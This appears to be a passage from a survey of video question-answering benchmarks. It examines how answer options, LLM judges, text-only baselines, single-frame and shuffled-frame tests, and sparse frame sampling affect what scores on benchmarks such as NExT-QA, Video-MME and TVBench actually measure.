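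Every model did worse without answer options, by between 15.8 and 26.0 percentage points. The abstract gives the drop as more than 25%, which is true of all 21 models as a share of their original score, but of only four in percentage points. GPT-4.1, the best model, fell from 64.0% to 40.8%.

Random guessing explains only part of this. The original questions had four to six options, so GPT-4.1's 64.0% becomes 52% to 57% after correcting for chance. Guessing would therefore account for 7 to 12 of the 23 points. The rest could arise because weak options can be eliminated, because marking is strict, or because recognising an answer is easier than producing it. In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly chose "ox cart" from a list of vehicles, but without the list it answered, "That's a horse".

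The drop was much smaller for counting questions (10 points for GPT-4.1) than for questions that require reasoning about a short part of the video (39 points). This fits the idea that options help most when they contain information. A list of neighbouring numbers gives little clue to how many people are in a video, while a list of possible reasons may include one the model would not have produced without it.

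One of Ma and colleagues' filters probably enlarged the drop. To remove easy questions, they excluded those that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly from a single frame both with and without options. They kept questions that it got right only with the options, so the final set favours questions where the options make a difference, at least for that model.

Removing the options also changed some rankings. InternVL3 scored 1.5 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL with options and 3.0 points lower without them. Ma and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores may be unreliable for ranking models, but with 1,289 questions, differences this small could be due to chance. All six proprietary models beat all 15 open ones in both formats, so the multiple-choice format seems to distort scores more than the broad ranking.

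*VirtueBench* (2026) reports even larger drops, of 24 to 49 points, for six models on three long-video benchmarks. InternVideo2.5 had the highest multiple-choice score on one of them, MLVU, but came fifth of six without options. These figures are weaker evidence than Ma and colleagues' because the two formats may not use the same questions. The filter for the open-ended version discards questions that can't be asked without options, such as which of several statements is true, and questions about how a character feels. Open-ended tests therefore tend to cover questions with short, definite answers. STAR's feasibility questions would be especially hard to convert because they often have several reasonable answers.

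Some models also lose points for declining to guess. If the frames a model receives don't show the relevant moment, the most accurate reply is that the frames don't give enough information, but most scoring rules mark this wrong and reward a lucky guess. *VirtueBench* suggests that such refusals explain Qwen2.5-VL's low scores. It accepts "not enough information" as the correct answer to its own questions whenever the frames don't contain the evidence.

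### Who marks the answers

*VideoEval-Pro* and *VirtueBench* both use GPT-4o as the judge. Under *VideoEval-Pro*'s rules, an answer is incorrect if it contains phrases such as "possibly" or "I think", while under *VirtueBench*'s rules the judge must ignore such phrases. If the correct answer is "an ox cart", then "possibly an ox cart" would be marked wrong on *VideoEval-Pro* but right on *VirtueBench*. A cautious model could therefore score lower on *VideoEval-Pro* for reasons unrelated to video.

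Even with clear rules, a judge that has only the reference answer can reject a correct reply. *CG-Bench* (2024) points out that long videos often allow several good answers to the same question. It has GPT-4o first decide whether it can mark the answer from the text alone. If not, GPT-4o is shown images from the video, though it can misread them.

*AutoEval-Video* instead uses separate marking rules written for each question. With these rules, GPT-4 marked about 97.0% of answers correctly, compared with 94.9% to 97.5% for a human marker. That is accurate enough for most purposes, although errors in 3% of answers could still change which of two close models scores higher if they mostly favour one of them. The figure also doesn't apply to judges that have only a short reference answer, and having to write rules for every question makes automatic marking much less convenient.

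## Answering without seeing the video

A blind baseline's score depends heavily on which model answers the questions without the video. On NExT-QA, two recent blind baselines differ by almost 19 points.

### Trained and untrained models

A text model trained on a benchmark's questions can learn patterns such as which answers are rarely correct. Wu and colleagues trained two such models on STAR: an LSTM, which processes text one word at a time, and BERT, an early transformer-based language model. Their accuracy ranged from 28.4% to 34.2% across the four question types. BERT averaged 31.5%, more than halfway from chance to the 36.8% that ClipBERT reached with the video. On prediction and feasibility questions, LCGN and HCRN, which also used the video, scored one to two points lower than BERT did without it.

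A general model that hasn't been fine-tuned on the benchmark, such as GPT-5, relies instead on general knowledge and on ruling out implausible options. It can answer questions that a small text model would get wrong, but it won't have learned the patterns in a benchmark's questions and answers unless its training data included them.

A text model trained on the benchmark is therefore the fairer comparison for a video model fine-tuned on it, while the natural comparison for a zero-shot video model is the same model without the video. In the studies discussed here, the only blind scores on STAR come from trained text models, so these low scores don't show that a current general model would also do badly without the video.

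### Blind scores on the four benchmarks

The scores below for untrained models come from three studies. Piercy and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Video-MME. Song and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, but their table doesn't show which model produced each score.

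| | Model without the video | Accuracy (%) | Chance (%) | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.3 | 20.0 | 0.25 |
| NExT-QA | Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 5 | 59.0 | 20.0 | 0.49 |
| STAR | LSTM, trained on STAR | 30.3 | 25.0 | 0.07 |
| STAR | BERT, trained on STAR | 31.5 | 25.0 | 0.09 |
| Perception Test | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 37.8 | 31.6 | 0.09 |
| Perception Test | Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 5 | 45.0 | 33.3 | 0.18 |
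| Video-MME | GPT-5 | 48.2 | 25.0 | 0.31 |
| Video-MME | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 25.0 | 0.44 |
| Video-MME | Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 5 | 56.7 | 25.0 | 0.42 |

Song and colleagues' other Perception Test score, 47%, comes from a separate set of results, probably for the other model. That implies a score of 52% on Video-MME.

Different prompts may explain part of the gap between the two NExT-QA scores. Piercy and colleagues used their normal prompt without the frames. Song and colleagues told the model that it would not see the video and asked it to "guess the most likely answer". A model that gets an ordinary question about a missing video may not make full use of the clues in the text. The models and samples also differed, so isolating the prompt's effect would require running one model with both prompts.

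A low blind score is therefore weak evidence that a question's text has no clues. In *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of memory for first-person video, one text model with eight billion parameters scored 23.8%, where chance was 25%. The paper concludes that its questions can't be answered from language alone. The result supports that conclusion only for models of similar ability, and a larger model might do better.

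Piercy and colleagues also tested five simple rules that need no model, such as picking the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. The best rule scored 23.0% on NExT-QA and 35.7% on Perception Test. Without the video, Gemini scored 20.3 points above chance on NExT-QA, and such a rule accounts for only three of those points. On Perception Test, the rule accounts for about four of Gemini's six points above chance. NExT-QA's main weakness therefore seems to be that the meaning of its questions and options helps a model guess the answer, which is harder to fix than a surface pattern.

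### Why Video-MME's makers reported less than 15%

In 2024, Fu and colleagues reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than 15% on Video-MME in a "question-only setting". But GPT-4o, also a 2024 model, scored 47.0% without the video in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

The reported score came from Fu and colleagues' filter. If Gemini could answer a question from the text alone, they sent it back to its writer. Their example is a question about the biggest achievement of Argentina's number 10 in 2022, which football fans can answer without the video.

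They don't say whether Gemini saw the options. If it did, 15% would be ten points below chance, and on 2,700 questions that is far too large a gap to be bad luck. But it is what one would expect from filtering against the same model. Suppose Gemini could answer 45 of every 100 draft questions from the text. The 55 that it got wrong stay in the benchmark, and it will mostly get them wrong again. If it then answers 30% of the 45 revised questions correctly, its new score is

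0.45 × 0.30 = 13.5%

The filter would have removed the questions that this particular model could answer, and a different model could still answer many of the rest.

The phrase "question-only" and the football example suggest instead that Gemini saw no options. If so, it had to produce each answer itself, so the 25% chance level doesn't apply and a score below 15% isn't surprising. But the filter would then have missed questions that a model can answer by ruling out options. Either way, the figure is weak evidence of how later models would do on the multiple-choice version.

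Video-MME-v2, which has up to eight options per question, is harder to answer without seeing the video than the original Video-MME. In the same column of Song and colleagues' results, accuracy on v2 is 29.3%, where chance is about 12.7%. Corrected for chance, that is 0.19, less than half the 0.42 on the original.

### Four ways to answer from text

Zhang and colleagues describe four ways in which models answer correctly without the video. Their examples come from Video-R1-260K, a collection of training questions, with answers from GPT-5-mini:

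- Cues in the wording: a question asks how a cookie changes "after being decorated", and the answer is that it becomes more colourful. The word "decorated" is enough.
- Outside knowledge: a question asks what a person relies on for support while descending a cliff. The answer is a rope, as anyone who knows about climbing would expect.
- Elimination: a question asks where a person is pouring cooking oil. Pouring it into the sink, onto the floor or onto the counter would be wasteful, which leaves the wok.
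- Imagined content: a question asks what a cat is doing. The model makes up a typical scene of a cat grooming itself, and the video happens to show exactly that.

The benchmarks include questions that someone could answer without seeing the video. They could use the wording of NExT-QA's guitar question, outside knowledge for Video-MME's Statue of Liberty question, and elimination for the NExT-QA question with an option in which one man surrounds several boys.

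These problems need different fixes. A writer can reword the cookie question or give the oil question more sensible wrong options. But there may be nothing wrong with the cat question, since cats also sleep and play, and a model that always answers "grooming" will fail on videos of them doing so. Lucky guesses average out if the same question is asked about many videos with different answers, as Pătrăucean and colleagues did in Perception Test.

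### How many questions text can answer

Zhang and colleagues conclude that 40% to 60% of the questions in popular benchmarks "can be answered from text alone". They base this on their blind models' accuracy on Video-MME and two benchmarks on expert subjects, VideoMMMU and MMVU.

Accuracy includes lucky guesses. After correction for chance, the Video-MME figures fall to about 31% for GPT-5 and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all seven models and three benchmarks, the corrected figures range from 27% to 57%. These figures still show a serious problem, but for Video-MME the claimed figure is too high for every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

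Zhang and colleagues checked whether guessing by position affected their selection of training questions. They rotated the options and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results agreed 97% of the time, which rules out a strong preference for any one position. However, a model that guesses that a cat is grooming will choose "grooming" wherever it appears, so a consistent answer can still be correct by luck.

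Even with the correction, a model gets credit when it can only rule out some of the options. The corrected figure is therefore best understood as a measure of how strong the clues in the text are, expressed as the share of fully answerable questions that would produce the same score.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that recent progress on these benchmarks comes mostly from models getting better at answering without the video. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.3% on Video-MME and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2%. They subtract this blind score from the score with video and find that the difference, or "visual gain", often stays flat or shrinks in newer or larger models.

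But the visual gain can shrink even if a model uses video just as well as before. Suppose an older model correctly answers 50 of 100 questions blind and 75 with the video, while a newer one answers 60 blind and 80 with the video. The gain falls from 25 to 20, yet each model correctly answers half of the questions it missed blind once it has the video (25 of 50 for the older model and 20 of 40 for the newer one). A fairer comparison would use a fixed set of questions that neither model can answer blind.

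### Whether a model with the video still uses the shortcut

A blind baseline shows that a model could have answered from the text alone, but the same model may work out the answer from the video when the video is available. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 46.4 points higher on NExT-QA with the video than without it. It therefore needed the video for at least 46.4% of the questions, but the video may have contributed to many of its other answers. The video can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In Song and colleagues' audit, one model answered 31 of 289 Video-MME questions correctly only without the video.

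A benchmark can test whether a model relies on a shortcut by making that shortcut lead to a wrong answer. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a benchmark, S-MME, in *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding*. It has 320 questions about videos that average 15 minutes. Each question has a distractor that looks right to someone who hasn't seen all the evidence. The text makes the distractor tempting in 148 questions, and a striking but misleading clip does so in the other 172. Human checkers confirmed that the full video supports only one answer.

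The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly and the percentage on which the model or person chose the tempting distractor.

| | Correct, all questions | Tempting distractor, all questions | Correct, text cases | Tempting distractor, text cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.2 | 3.2 | 92.4 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.2 | 16.1 | 54.1 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 20.5 | 47.2 | 18.6 |
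| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.5 | 44.0 | 22.2 | 41.7 |

Qwen3-VL's errors clearly follow the shortcut. Assuming four options per question, it would have chosen each wrong option in about 26% of the text cases if its errors were spread evenly, but it chose the tempting one in 41.7%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, an even spread would give 15.3%, and it chose the tempting option in 14.2%. Gemini made many mistakes, but these figures give no evidence that the tempting wording caused them.

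Even Qwen3-VL may sometimes have guessed from the text because the frames it was shown lacked the evidence. It got 64 frames per video, or about one every 11 seconds on the text cases, and some of the evidence may have fallen between them. Liang and colleagues found that more frames raised accuracy, but that choices of the tempting distractor fell more slowly.

They also tried to correct the problem inside the model without retraining it. Their method, CLEAR, runs the model on the full set of frames, on the question alone, and on a few clips that the model finds most relevant. It compares the model's internal states just before the answer and shifts the full-video state away from the other two:

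new state = full + α(full − question only) + α(full − few clips)

Here α sets the size of the shift, and a value of 0.15 gave the best accuracy on S-MME. The method applies each shift only when the two states differ enough.

The question-only part alone raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the text cases from 22.2% to 26.1%. Both parts together raised its Video-MME score from 65.1% to 70.9% with the same number of frames. These gains are fairly good evidence that guesses from incomplete information had been overriding evidence the model already had, but they don't show how many of its correct answers also came from such guesses.

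Training can strengthen a model's habit of answering without using the video. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all of Video-R1-260K and, separately, on the 69.1% of its questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong without the images or videos. With 64 frames, the model trained on the smaller set scored an average of 6.2 points higher across three benchmarks. But two thirds of that gain came from MMVU, and the improvement on Video-MME was only 2.2 points.

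### When prior knowledge is part of understanding

People also use prior knowledge when they watch a video. Someone who sees a plane and long lines in the snow can explain the lines only if they know that planes leave tracks. A test that excluded all prior knowledge would measure something much narrower than understanding.

*DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person with dementia pushes a caregiver's hand away while getting dressed. The person is probably startled if the caregiver has just reached out without warning, but pain is more likely if nothing prompted the push. Telling these apart requires both the video, to see what came before the push, and clinical knowledge, to understand why it matters.

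Another of their questions is about how to encourage someone to take medication without forcing them or arguing. A model can answer this from clinical knowledge alone. The question is useful for testing a system meant to advise caregivers, but a correct answer is not evidence that the system understood the video.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues therefore keep such questions and report them separately. To identify them, they gave GPT-4o each question five times without the video, with the options in a different order each time, and required five correct answers. With four options, random guessing would pass this test about once in a thousand tries. AI models working from a transcript had written the 2,023 questions, and 12.4% were meant to be answerable without the video, but 49.8% turned out to be. Such models are evidently bad at predicting which of their questions can be answered without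 the video.

The same separation would make Video-MME's scores clearer. Video-MME requires every question to depend on the video, so by its own standard the total shouldn't include questions that a model can answer from knowledge alone. NExT-QA is meant to test explanations of everyday actions, which require common sense, so common sense is a problem there only when it replaces the video instead of helping to interpret it.

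### Writing questions that resist blind models

*NARU* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long Japanese videos, uses the kind of blind test used for Video-MME to revise its questions. A model tries to answer each question without seeing the video. If it succeeds, a second AI agent looks for the clue that revealed the answer, such as the correct option being the only polite one, and a third rewrites the question or its options. The process repeats until blind accuracy is close to chance or it reaches the limit on rounds.

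Native speakers had already checked the questions and fixed wrong or missing answers before the rewriting loop began. Afterwards, a new group checked all 1,483 rewritten items against the videos and revised 532 of them, including 436 corrections to the answers. The loop had probably introduced many of these errors, because a rewrite that makes the right answer harder to guess can easily make it less accurate.

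Huang and colleagues don't report a blind score for the finished benchmark, so it is unclear how well the loop worked or whether the human corrections brought back some of the clues. With video, Gemini 3 Flash scored 76.2%, but the five open models scored between 29.6% and 39.8%, where chance is 25%. This hints that the text has no obvious clues, since those should have helped the weaker models too. Stronger models may still find subtler ones, particularly since Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the questions and took the blind test.

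A filter that uses several blind models depends less on the weaknesses of any one. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), a study of traffic videos, includes a filter that drops a question if more than one of four text-only models gets it right. This rule can also drop questions because of lucky guesses. With four options and independent random guesses, it would drop 26% of questions that contain no clues. Requiring three correct answers would reduce that to about 5%, but more questions with real clues would remain.

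Open-ended questions are another defence, though their answers are harder to mark. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark of brief events, six models answered only 1.3% to 11.0% of the open-ended questions correctly without the video.

Pairing videos makes clues in the text less useful while keeping the multiple-choice format. Many of the training films in *DementiaCare-Bench* show the same incident twice, once with a common but unhelpful response from the caregiver and once with the response that experts recommend. Both clips come with the same question about whether the response was appropriate, but the correct answers differ. A model that gives the same answer each time gets exactly one of the two right, however much it knows about dementia. Such pairs are easier to film from a script, as in Perception Test, than to find among existing videos.

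## Answering from one frame or from shuffled frames

A question that a blind model can't answer may still need only a glance at the video. Suppose a clip shows several people in a kitchen. A question about it could need one of three things:

- Some visual evidence: "What colour is the kettle?" One frame is enough. This need shows up when a single-frame baseline, the accuracy of a model that sees one frame, is higher than the blind baseline.
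- Evidence from several moments: "How many different people use the kettle?" The model has to see each person, but in any order. This need shows up when many frames in random order give a better score than one frame.
- Evidence in order: "Which did the woman touch first, the kettle or the toaster?" A shuffled-frame test, which compares accuracy with frames in their true order and in random order, can detect this need.

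### Choosing the best frame

Early single-frame baselines used a random or middle frame. If that frame was blurred or missed the event, the model could fail on a question it would have answered correctly with a better frame. Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, built a stronger baseline called the atemporal probe, or ATP. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. A small network receives a set of frames without their order and picks one. ATP then chooses the answer that CLIP matches best with that frame. The small network learns from the benchmark's training questions, but CLIP doesn't change.

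The table gives accuracy on NExT-QA in percent. HGA was the best model in the original 2021 tests.

| | Causal | Temporal | Descriptive | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with one frame | 43.8 | 39.0 | 53.1 | 43.7 |
| ATP | 48.3 | 46.7 | 58.9 | 49.2 |
| HGA | 46.3 | 50.7 | 59.3 | 49.7 |
| ATP, hard subset | 19.6 | 22.6 | 23.9 | 20.2 |
| HGA, hard subset | 43.3 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 44.1 |

ATP came within half a point of HGA overall and beat it on causal questions. This is good evidence that HGA gained little from the order of events, but slightly weaker evidence that one frame is enough, because ATP compares all the frames before picking one.

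Buch and colleagues used the confidence and agreement of several ATP models to find a harder subset of NExT-QA. ATP scores about 20% on this subset, largely because they used ATP to choose the questions. HGA's score is more informative, and it fell by less than six points. However, a text-only model trained on NExT-QA scored 42.6% on the full set of causal questions, so the video may have contributed little to HGA's 43.3% on the hard ones. *CircuitProbe* (2025) describes a similar filter for STAR that removes interaction and sequence questions that a single frame or common sense can answer.

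### Learning from one frame at a time

In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) trained a model called Singularity on one random frame per video at each step. Its score shows whether a model has to learn from sequences of frames to do well. The score isn't a single-frame baseline, because the model usually got 12 frames at test time.

On two older benchmarks, training Singularity on four ordered frames instead of single frames barely improved its scores, which rose from 43.5% to 43.9% on MSRVTT-QA and from 43.1% to 44.1% on ActivityNet-QA. Lei and colleagues call this a "static appearance bias" in the datasets.

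Another experiment indicates that the four-frame version could use the order of frames when a task required it. Lei and colleagues had both versions match short clips of hand actions to descriptions such as "Throwing keys in the air and catching it". The single-frame version ranked a correct clip first for 36.4% of the descriptions, and the four-frame version for 44.1%. When "something" replaced the names of the objects, the single-frame version scored 42.0% and the four-frame version 77.0%.

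The gap between one frame and the full video also depends on how a model was trained. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhu and Kong (2023) treat this gap as a measure of "true temporality". They trained their model to be unsure of its answers to before-and-after questions when the frames were shuffled. On NExT-QA's validation set, this widened the gap from 3.0 to 5.5 points. But accuracy with the full video rose only from 58.0% to 58.3%, while accuracy with the middle frame fell from 55.0% to 52.8%. Most of the increase in the gap came from lower accuracy with one frame, so it is weak evidence that the model reasons better about time.

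### TVBench

*Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) tested the video model Tarsier-34B on several benchmarks with different parts of the input removed or rearranged. MVBench has 20 tasks meant to require following events over time, and TVBench is the paper's own replacement for it. Accuracy is in percent.

| Input | NExT-QA | MVBench | TVBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
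| Text only | 47.6 | 35.7 | 34.4 |
| One random frame | 71.3 | 45.1 | 35.0 |
| Shuffled frames | 78.5 | 61.2 | 38.0 |
| Reversed video | 77.6 | 67.7 | 27.2 |
| Normal video | 79.0 | 67.6 | 55.5 |

On NExT-QA, one random frame added almost 24 points to the text-only score. Using more frames in shuffled order added another seven points, and putting them in the correct order added half a point. Temporal questions make up almost a third of the multiple-choice items. Even if the whole half-point loss from shuffling came from these questions, their accuracy would have dropped by less than two points.

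On MVBench, shuffling the frames lowered Tarsier's score by 6.4 points, but reversing the video didn't lower it, so the score evidently didn't depend on the direction of time. Shuffling may have lowered the score because it also breaks up smooth motion.

TVBench has 2,654 questions in ten tasks, with videos from eight existing datasets, including STAR, Perception Test and CLEVRER. Cores and colleagues used short templates that reveal little about the answer. In the action-sequence task, both options are actions that occur in the video, so recognising one of them isn't enough to choose between them. For tasks with a fixed list of options, such as the beginning, middle or end of the video, each option is correct equally often.

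The results for reversed videos are the best evidence that Tarsier used frame order on TVBench. On questions about the direction in which an object moves, where random guessing would score 25%, it scored 48.3% with the normal video, 18.1% with shuffled frames and 4.3% with the video reversed. An object that moves left in the original moves right in the reversed version, so a model that follows the motion picks the opposite of the answer marked correct.

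Single frames in TVBench still contain some clues to the answers. GPT-4o got 62.1% of the action-sequence questions right from one frame, where chance is 50%. But its overall one-frame score was only 2.5 points above chance, while people scored 94.8% with the video.

### Minimal video pairs

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of videos to block shortcuts. The two videos in each pair look very similar and come with the same question, but have opposite correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. The benchmark, MVP, has about 55,000 items from nine sources, including first-person video, robot recordings and tests of intuitive physics.

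Random guessing gets both answers right 25% of the time. A model that relies only on the question gives the same answer twice and scores zero. In 2025 the best open model scored 40.2%, and people scored 92.9%. Corrected for chance, these scores are 0.20 and 0.91.

A question about paired videos may still be answerable without knowing the order of the frames. If a cup ends up on the left in one video and on the right in the other, the last frame of each is enough. Pairing rules out answers based on what the two videos have in common, but each pair would still need a single-frame test to show that it requires more than one moment.

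Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) report more recent results in *V-JEPA-LM*, where they tested open models with 32 frames per video. The table includes their own model and others with about eight billion parameters. The human scores come from the benchmarks' own papers.

| | NExT-QA | TVBench | MVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-8B | 85.7 | 62.7 | 49.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 85.4 | 64.1 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.1 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
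| V-JEPA-LM, Qwen3 version | 81.2 | 75.3 | 58.1 |
| People | 88.4 | 94.8 | 92.9 |

V-JEPA-LM has the lowest NExT-QA score of the four models but leads on TVBench by 11 points and on MVP by nine. NExT-QA scores would therefore mislead someone choosing a model to follow motion. Some of V-JEPA-LM's lead may come from its training data, since about 6% of the examples were questions about changes to clips, such as reversing, mirroring or speeding them up. A few of these questions resemble TVBench's tasks, including one that asks whether an action comes at the beginning, middle or end.

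### Checking every question in DementiaCare-Bench

In DementiaCare-Bench, Sheikholeslami and colleagues label each question by the least information GPT-4o needs to answer it. GPT-4o first gets the text alone, then one frame, then all the sampled frames in random order, and finally the same frames in their true order. Each condition requires five correct answers out of five.

A question is "LLM-Answerable" if GPT-4o can answer it correctly from the text alone, "Semantic" if GPT-4o needs one frame or shuffled frames, and "Temporal" if GPT-4o needs the frames in order. Questions that GPT-4o fails under all four conditions are left out. Because "Semantic" covers both the single-frame and shuffled-frame conditions, the label doesn't show whether a question needs one moment or several.

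AI models wrote the questions, 77.7% of which were meant to need ordered frames, but only 34.8% were labelled "Temporal". Relying on the intended categories would have more than doubled the benchmark's apparent share of temporal questions. Across 12 models, accuracy averaged 17 points lower on the questions that needed ordered frames. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 87.3% on LLM-Answerable questions, 85.7% on Semantic ones and 69.8% on Temporal ones.

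The labels describe what GPT-4o needs to answer each question, though, and another model may need something different. On a held-out set, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 55.3% of the Temporal questions correctly without any frames. Some questions have only two options, but many have four, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole score.

Requiring five correct answers also causes some mislabelling. Suppose GPT-4o has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, whatever it is shown. It then has about a 33% chance of passing any one condition. The chance that it fails the first three and passes the last is

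0.67³ × 0.33 ≈ 10%

One in ten such questions would be labelled Temporal even though the order of the frames makes no difference.

GPT-4o also does poorly on questions about time. It scored only 39.9% on TVBench with the normal video, less than seven points above chance. Because GPT-4o couldn't answer them, DementiaCare-Bench's filter may therefore have removed many questions that do require seeing the frames in order. Sheikholeslami and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has no questions too hard for GPT-4o, and suggest filtering with several models that aren't being tested.

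### When shuffling barely lowers the score

In the audit by Song and colleagues, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy with shuffled frames. Such a small drop could mean that a benchmark doesn't test time, but it has other possible explanations.

A model may ignore frame order even when a question depends on it, so shuffling the frames may not lower its score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 four-option questions, 40 of which can't be answered without knowing the order. A model that answers the other 60 correctly and guesses on these 40 gets 70 right on average, whether or not the frames are shuffled. A model that makes full use of order gets all 100 right with ordered frames, but averages 70 with shuffled ones.

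Kim and colleagues found a clear case of a model failing to use the timing information in its video encoder's output, even though the questions tested for it. They asked about differences in playback speed, with three possible answers. A simple classifier could identify the correct answer from the encoder's output 86.7% of the time, but the full model answered correctly only 33.7% of the time. It gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed copy in 89% of cases. After training on questions that depended on such changes, the same type of model scored 92.8%.

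This is a less likely explanation for Tarsier's result on NExT-QA, because shuffling the frames lowered its TVBench score by 17.5 points. Tarsier can use frame order, so most of the NExT-QA questions it answered correctly probably don't require the frames to be in order, although the 21% it got wrong might.

A model can also infer the order of shuffled frames from their content. If the frames show whole eggs, batter and a finished cake, a model that knows about baking can put them back in order. A question about what the person did after cracking the eggs may therefore test knowledge of how events usually unfold, even though shuffling doesn't affect the score. Using this knowledge is a shortcut only if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model tracks the order of events in the particular video.

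Finally, shuffling frames can lower a model's score only slightly if the score is already near chance. On TVBench's egocentric-sequence task, where chance is 25% and people scored 90%, Tarsier scored 24.5% with ordered frames and 23.0% with shuffled ones. The drop is small because Tarsier couldn't do the task, so it doesn't show whether the task requires frame order.

Reporting the share of accuracy that a model keeps after shuffling can hide this problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro's TVBench score fell from 47.6% to 36.1% with shuffled frames, so it kept 76% of its accuracy. But chance is 33.3%, so its lead over chance fell from 14.3 points to 2.8, about a fifth of the original lead.

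The table shows what different combinations of results support. "High" means well above chance, and each conclusion applies to the model tested.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Text-only score is as high as the score with video | The model can answer without the video, so the other tests say little about what it needs to see |
| One frame scores well above text only, and the full video adds little | Most of the questions it gets right need some visual evidence, but only from one moment |
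| Shuffled frames score well above one frame, and true order adds little | Seeing several moments helps, but the model either doesn't need their order or can work it out from the content |
| Shuffling lowers a high score, but reversing the video doesn't | Broken-up motion probably caused the drop, since the direction of time made no difference |
| Shuffling lowers a high score, and reversing takes it below chance | The model follows the order of events, and the questions depend on it |
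| Ordered and shuffled scores are both near chance | Nothing about whether the questions need order; that takes people or a stronger model |
| Ordered and shuffled scores are similar and well short of perfect | The questions it gets right may not need order, but those it gets wrong still might |

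## Video length, the evidence a question needs and the frames a model sees

Single-frame and shuffled-frame tests can only compare the frames a model gets, and with a long video those frames may leave out the evidence. Suppose a question is about the title on the first slide of an hour-long lecture. The slide might be visible for ten of the video's 3,600 seconds, and a model might get 32 frames. Video length, the amount of evidence and the frame budget (the number of frames the model gets) can vary separately, and each can make a question hard in a different way.

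### How much of the video is evidence

*EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik, 2023) introduced certificate length as a measure of how much video evidence a question needs. An item's certificate is the smallest set of sub-clips a person would need to watch to be convinced that the marked answer is right. The certificate length is the total length of those sub-clips.

By design, the measure excludes the work of finding the sub-clips. It also assumes the person knows the dataset's rules. For example, if every clip in a collection shows exactly one action, a fraction of a second of skiing is enough to confirm the label "skiing". Without that rule, the person would have to watch the whole clip to make sure nothing else happened. The shortest possible certificate is 0.1 seconds, and sub-clips less than five seconds apart count as one.

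EgoSchema has over 5,000 five-option questions on three-minute clips of first-person video. Language models wrote the questions and options from people's written descriptions of the clips. After a blind filter, annotators checked the answers and rejected any question with a certificate shorter than 30 seconds. About a fifth to a quarter of the questions passed the first round of these checks. In a random sample of 100 questions, the median certificate length was about 100 seconds.

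People didn't always need that much video. They answered 67.0% of the questions correctly in under a minute, compared with 75.0% with no time limit. They may have skipped through the clips, but picking the most likely of five options also takes less evidence than confirming that an answer is right. Certificate length can therefore overstate how much of a video a model needs to answer a question.

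It also doesn't measure how hard the evidence is to use. In Video-MME's question about an injured man, the two relevant moments are 24 minutes apart. A few seconds of each might convince a person of the answer, but a model has to connect them. By contrast, confirming that a dog never appears in a film means watching all of it, but only requires recognising a dog at each moment.

### The evidence in Video-MME

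Fu and colleagues measured certificate lengths for a sample of Video-MME's questions. The table gives their results in seconds.

| | Average video length | Median certificate length | Median certificate as a share of average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos (under 2 minutes) | 82.5 | 26.0 | 32% |
| Medium videos (4 to 15 minutes) | 562.7 | 164.7 | 29% |
| Long videos (30 to 60 minutes) | 2,385.5 | 890.7 | 37% |

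The sample had 90 videos, three from each of the 30 classes, so each row probably covers about 30 videos. This may be why the average for long videos differs from the 2,466.7 seconds that Fu and colleagues give for the full set. The medians are rough estimates, but they suggest that the evidence for a question takes up about a third of the video in every length band, so questions about longer videos require more footage to answer.

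Even when the median is long, many questions may need only a moment of video. LVBench, the long-video benchmark that Piercy and colleagues relabelled, is more informative because it marks the relevant segment for nearly every question, as NExT-GQA does for short videos. Its 103 videos average 4,101 seconds, according to *Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand* (2026). *WorldMM* (2025) uses the marks to sort LVBench's questions into those that need less than 30 seconds of video, 30 seconds to five minutes, or more than five minutes. Results for these groups can show whether a model has difficulty finding a brief event in an hour of footage or combining many minutes of evidence.

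### What even sampling misses

Suppose a model gets 32 evenly spaced frames from a video of 2,467 seconds, the average for Video-MME's long videos. The frames are 77 seconds apart, so the chance that one of them shows a particular five-second event is

5 / 77 ≈ 6%

If the question depends on two such events, at unrelated times, the chance of catching both is less than half a percent.

| Frames | Seconds between frames | Chance of catching one 5-second event | Chance of catching two |
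|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 308 | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 32 | 77 | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 39 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 384 | 6.4 | 78% | 61% |
| 1,233 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

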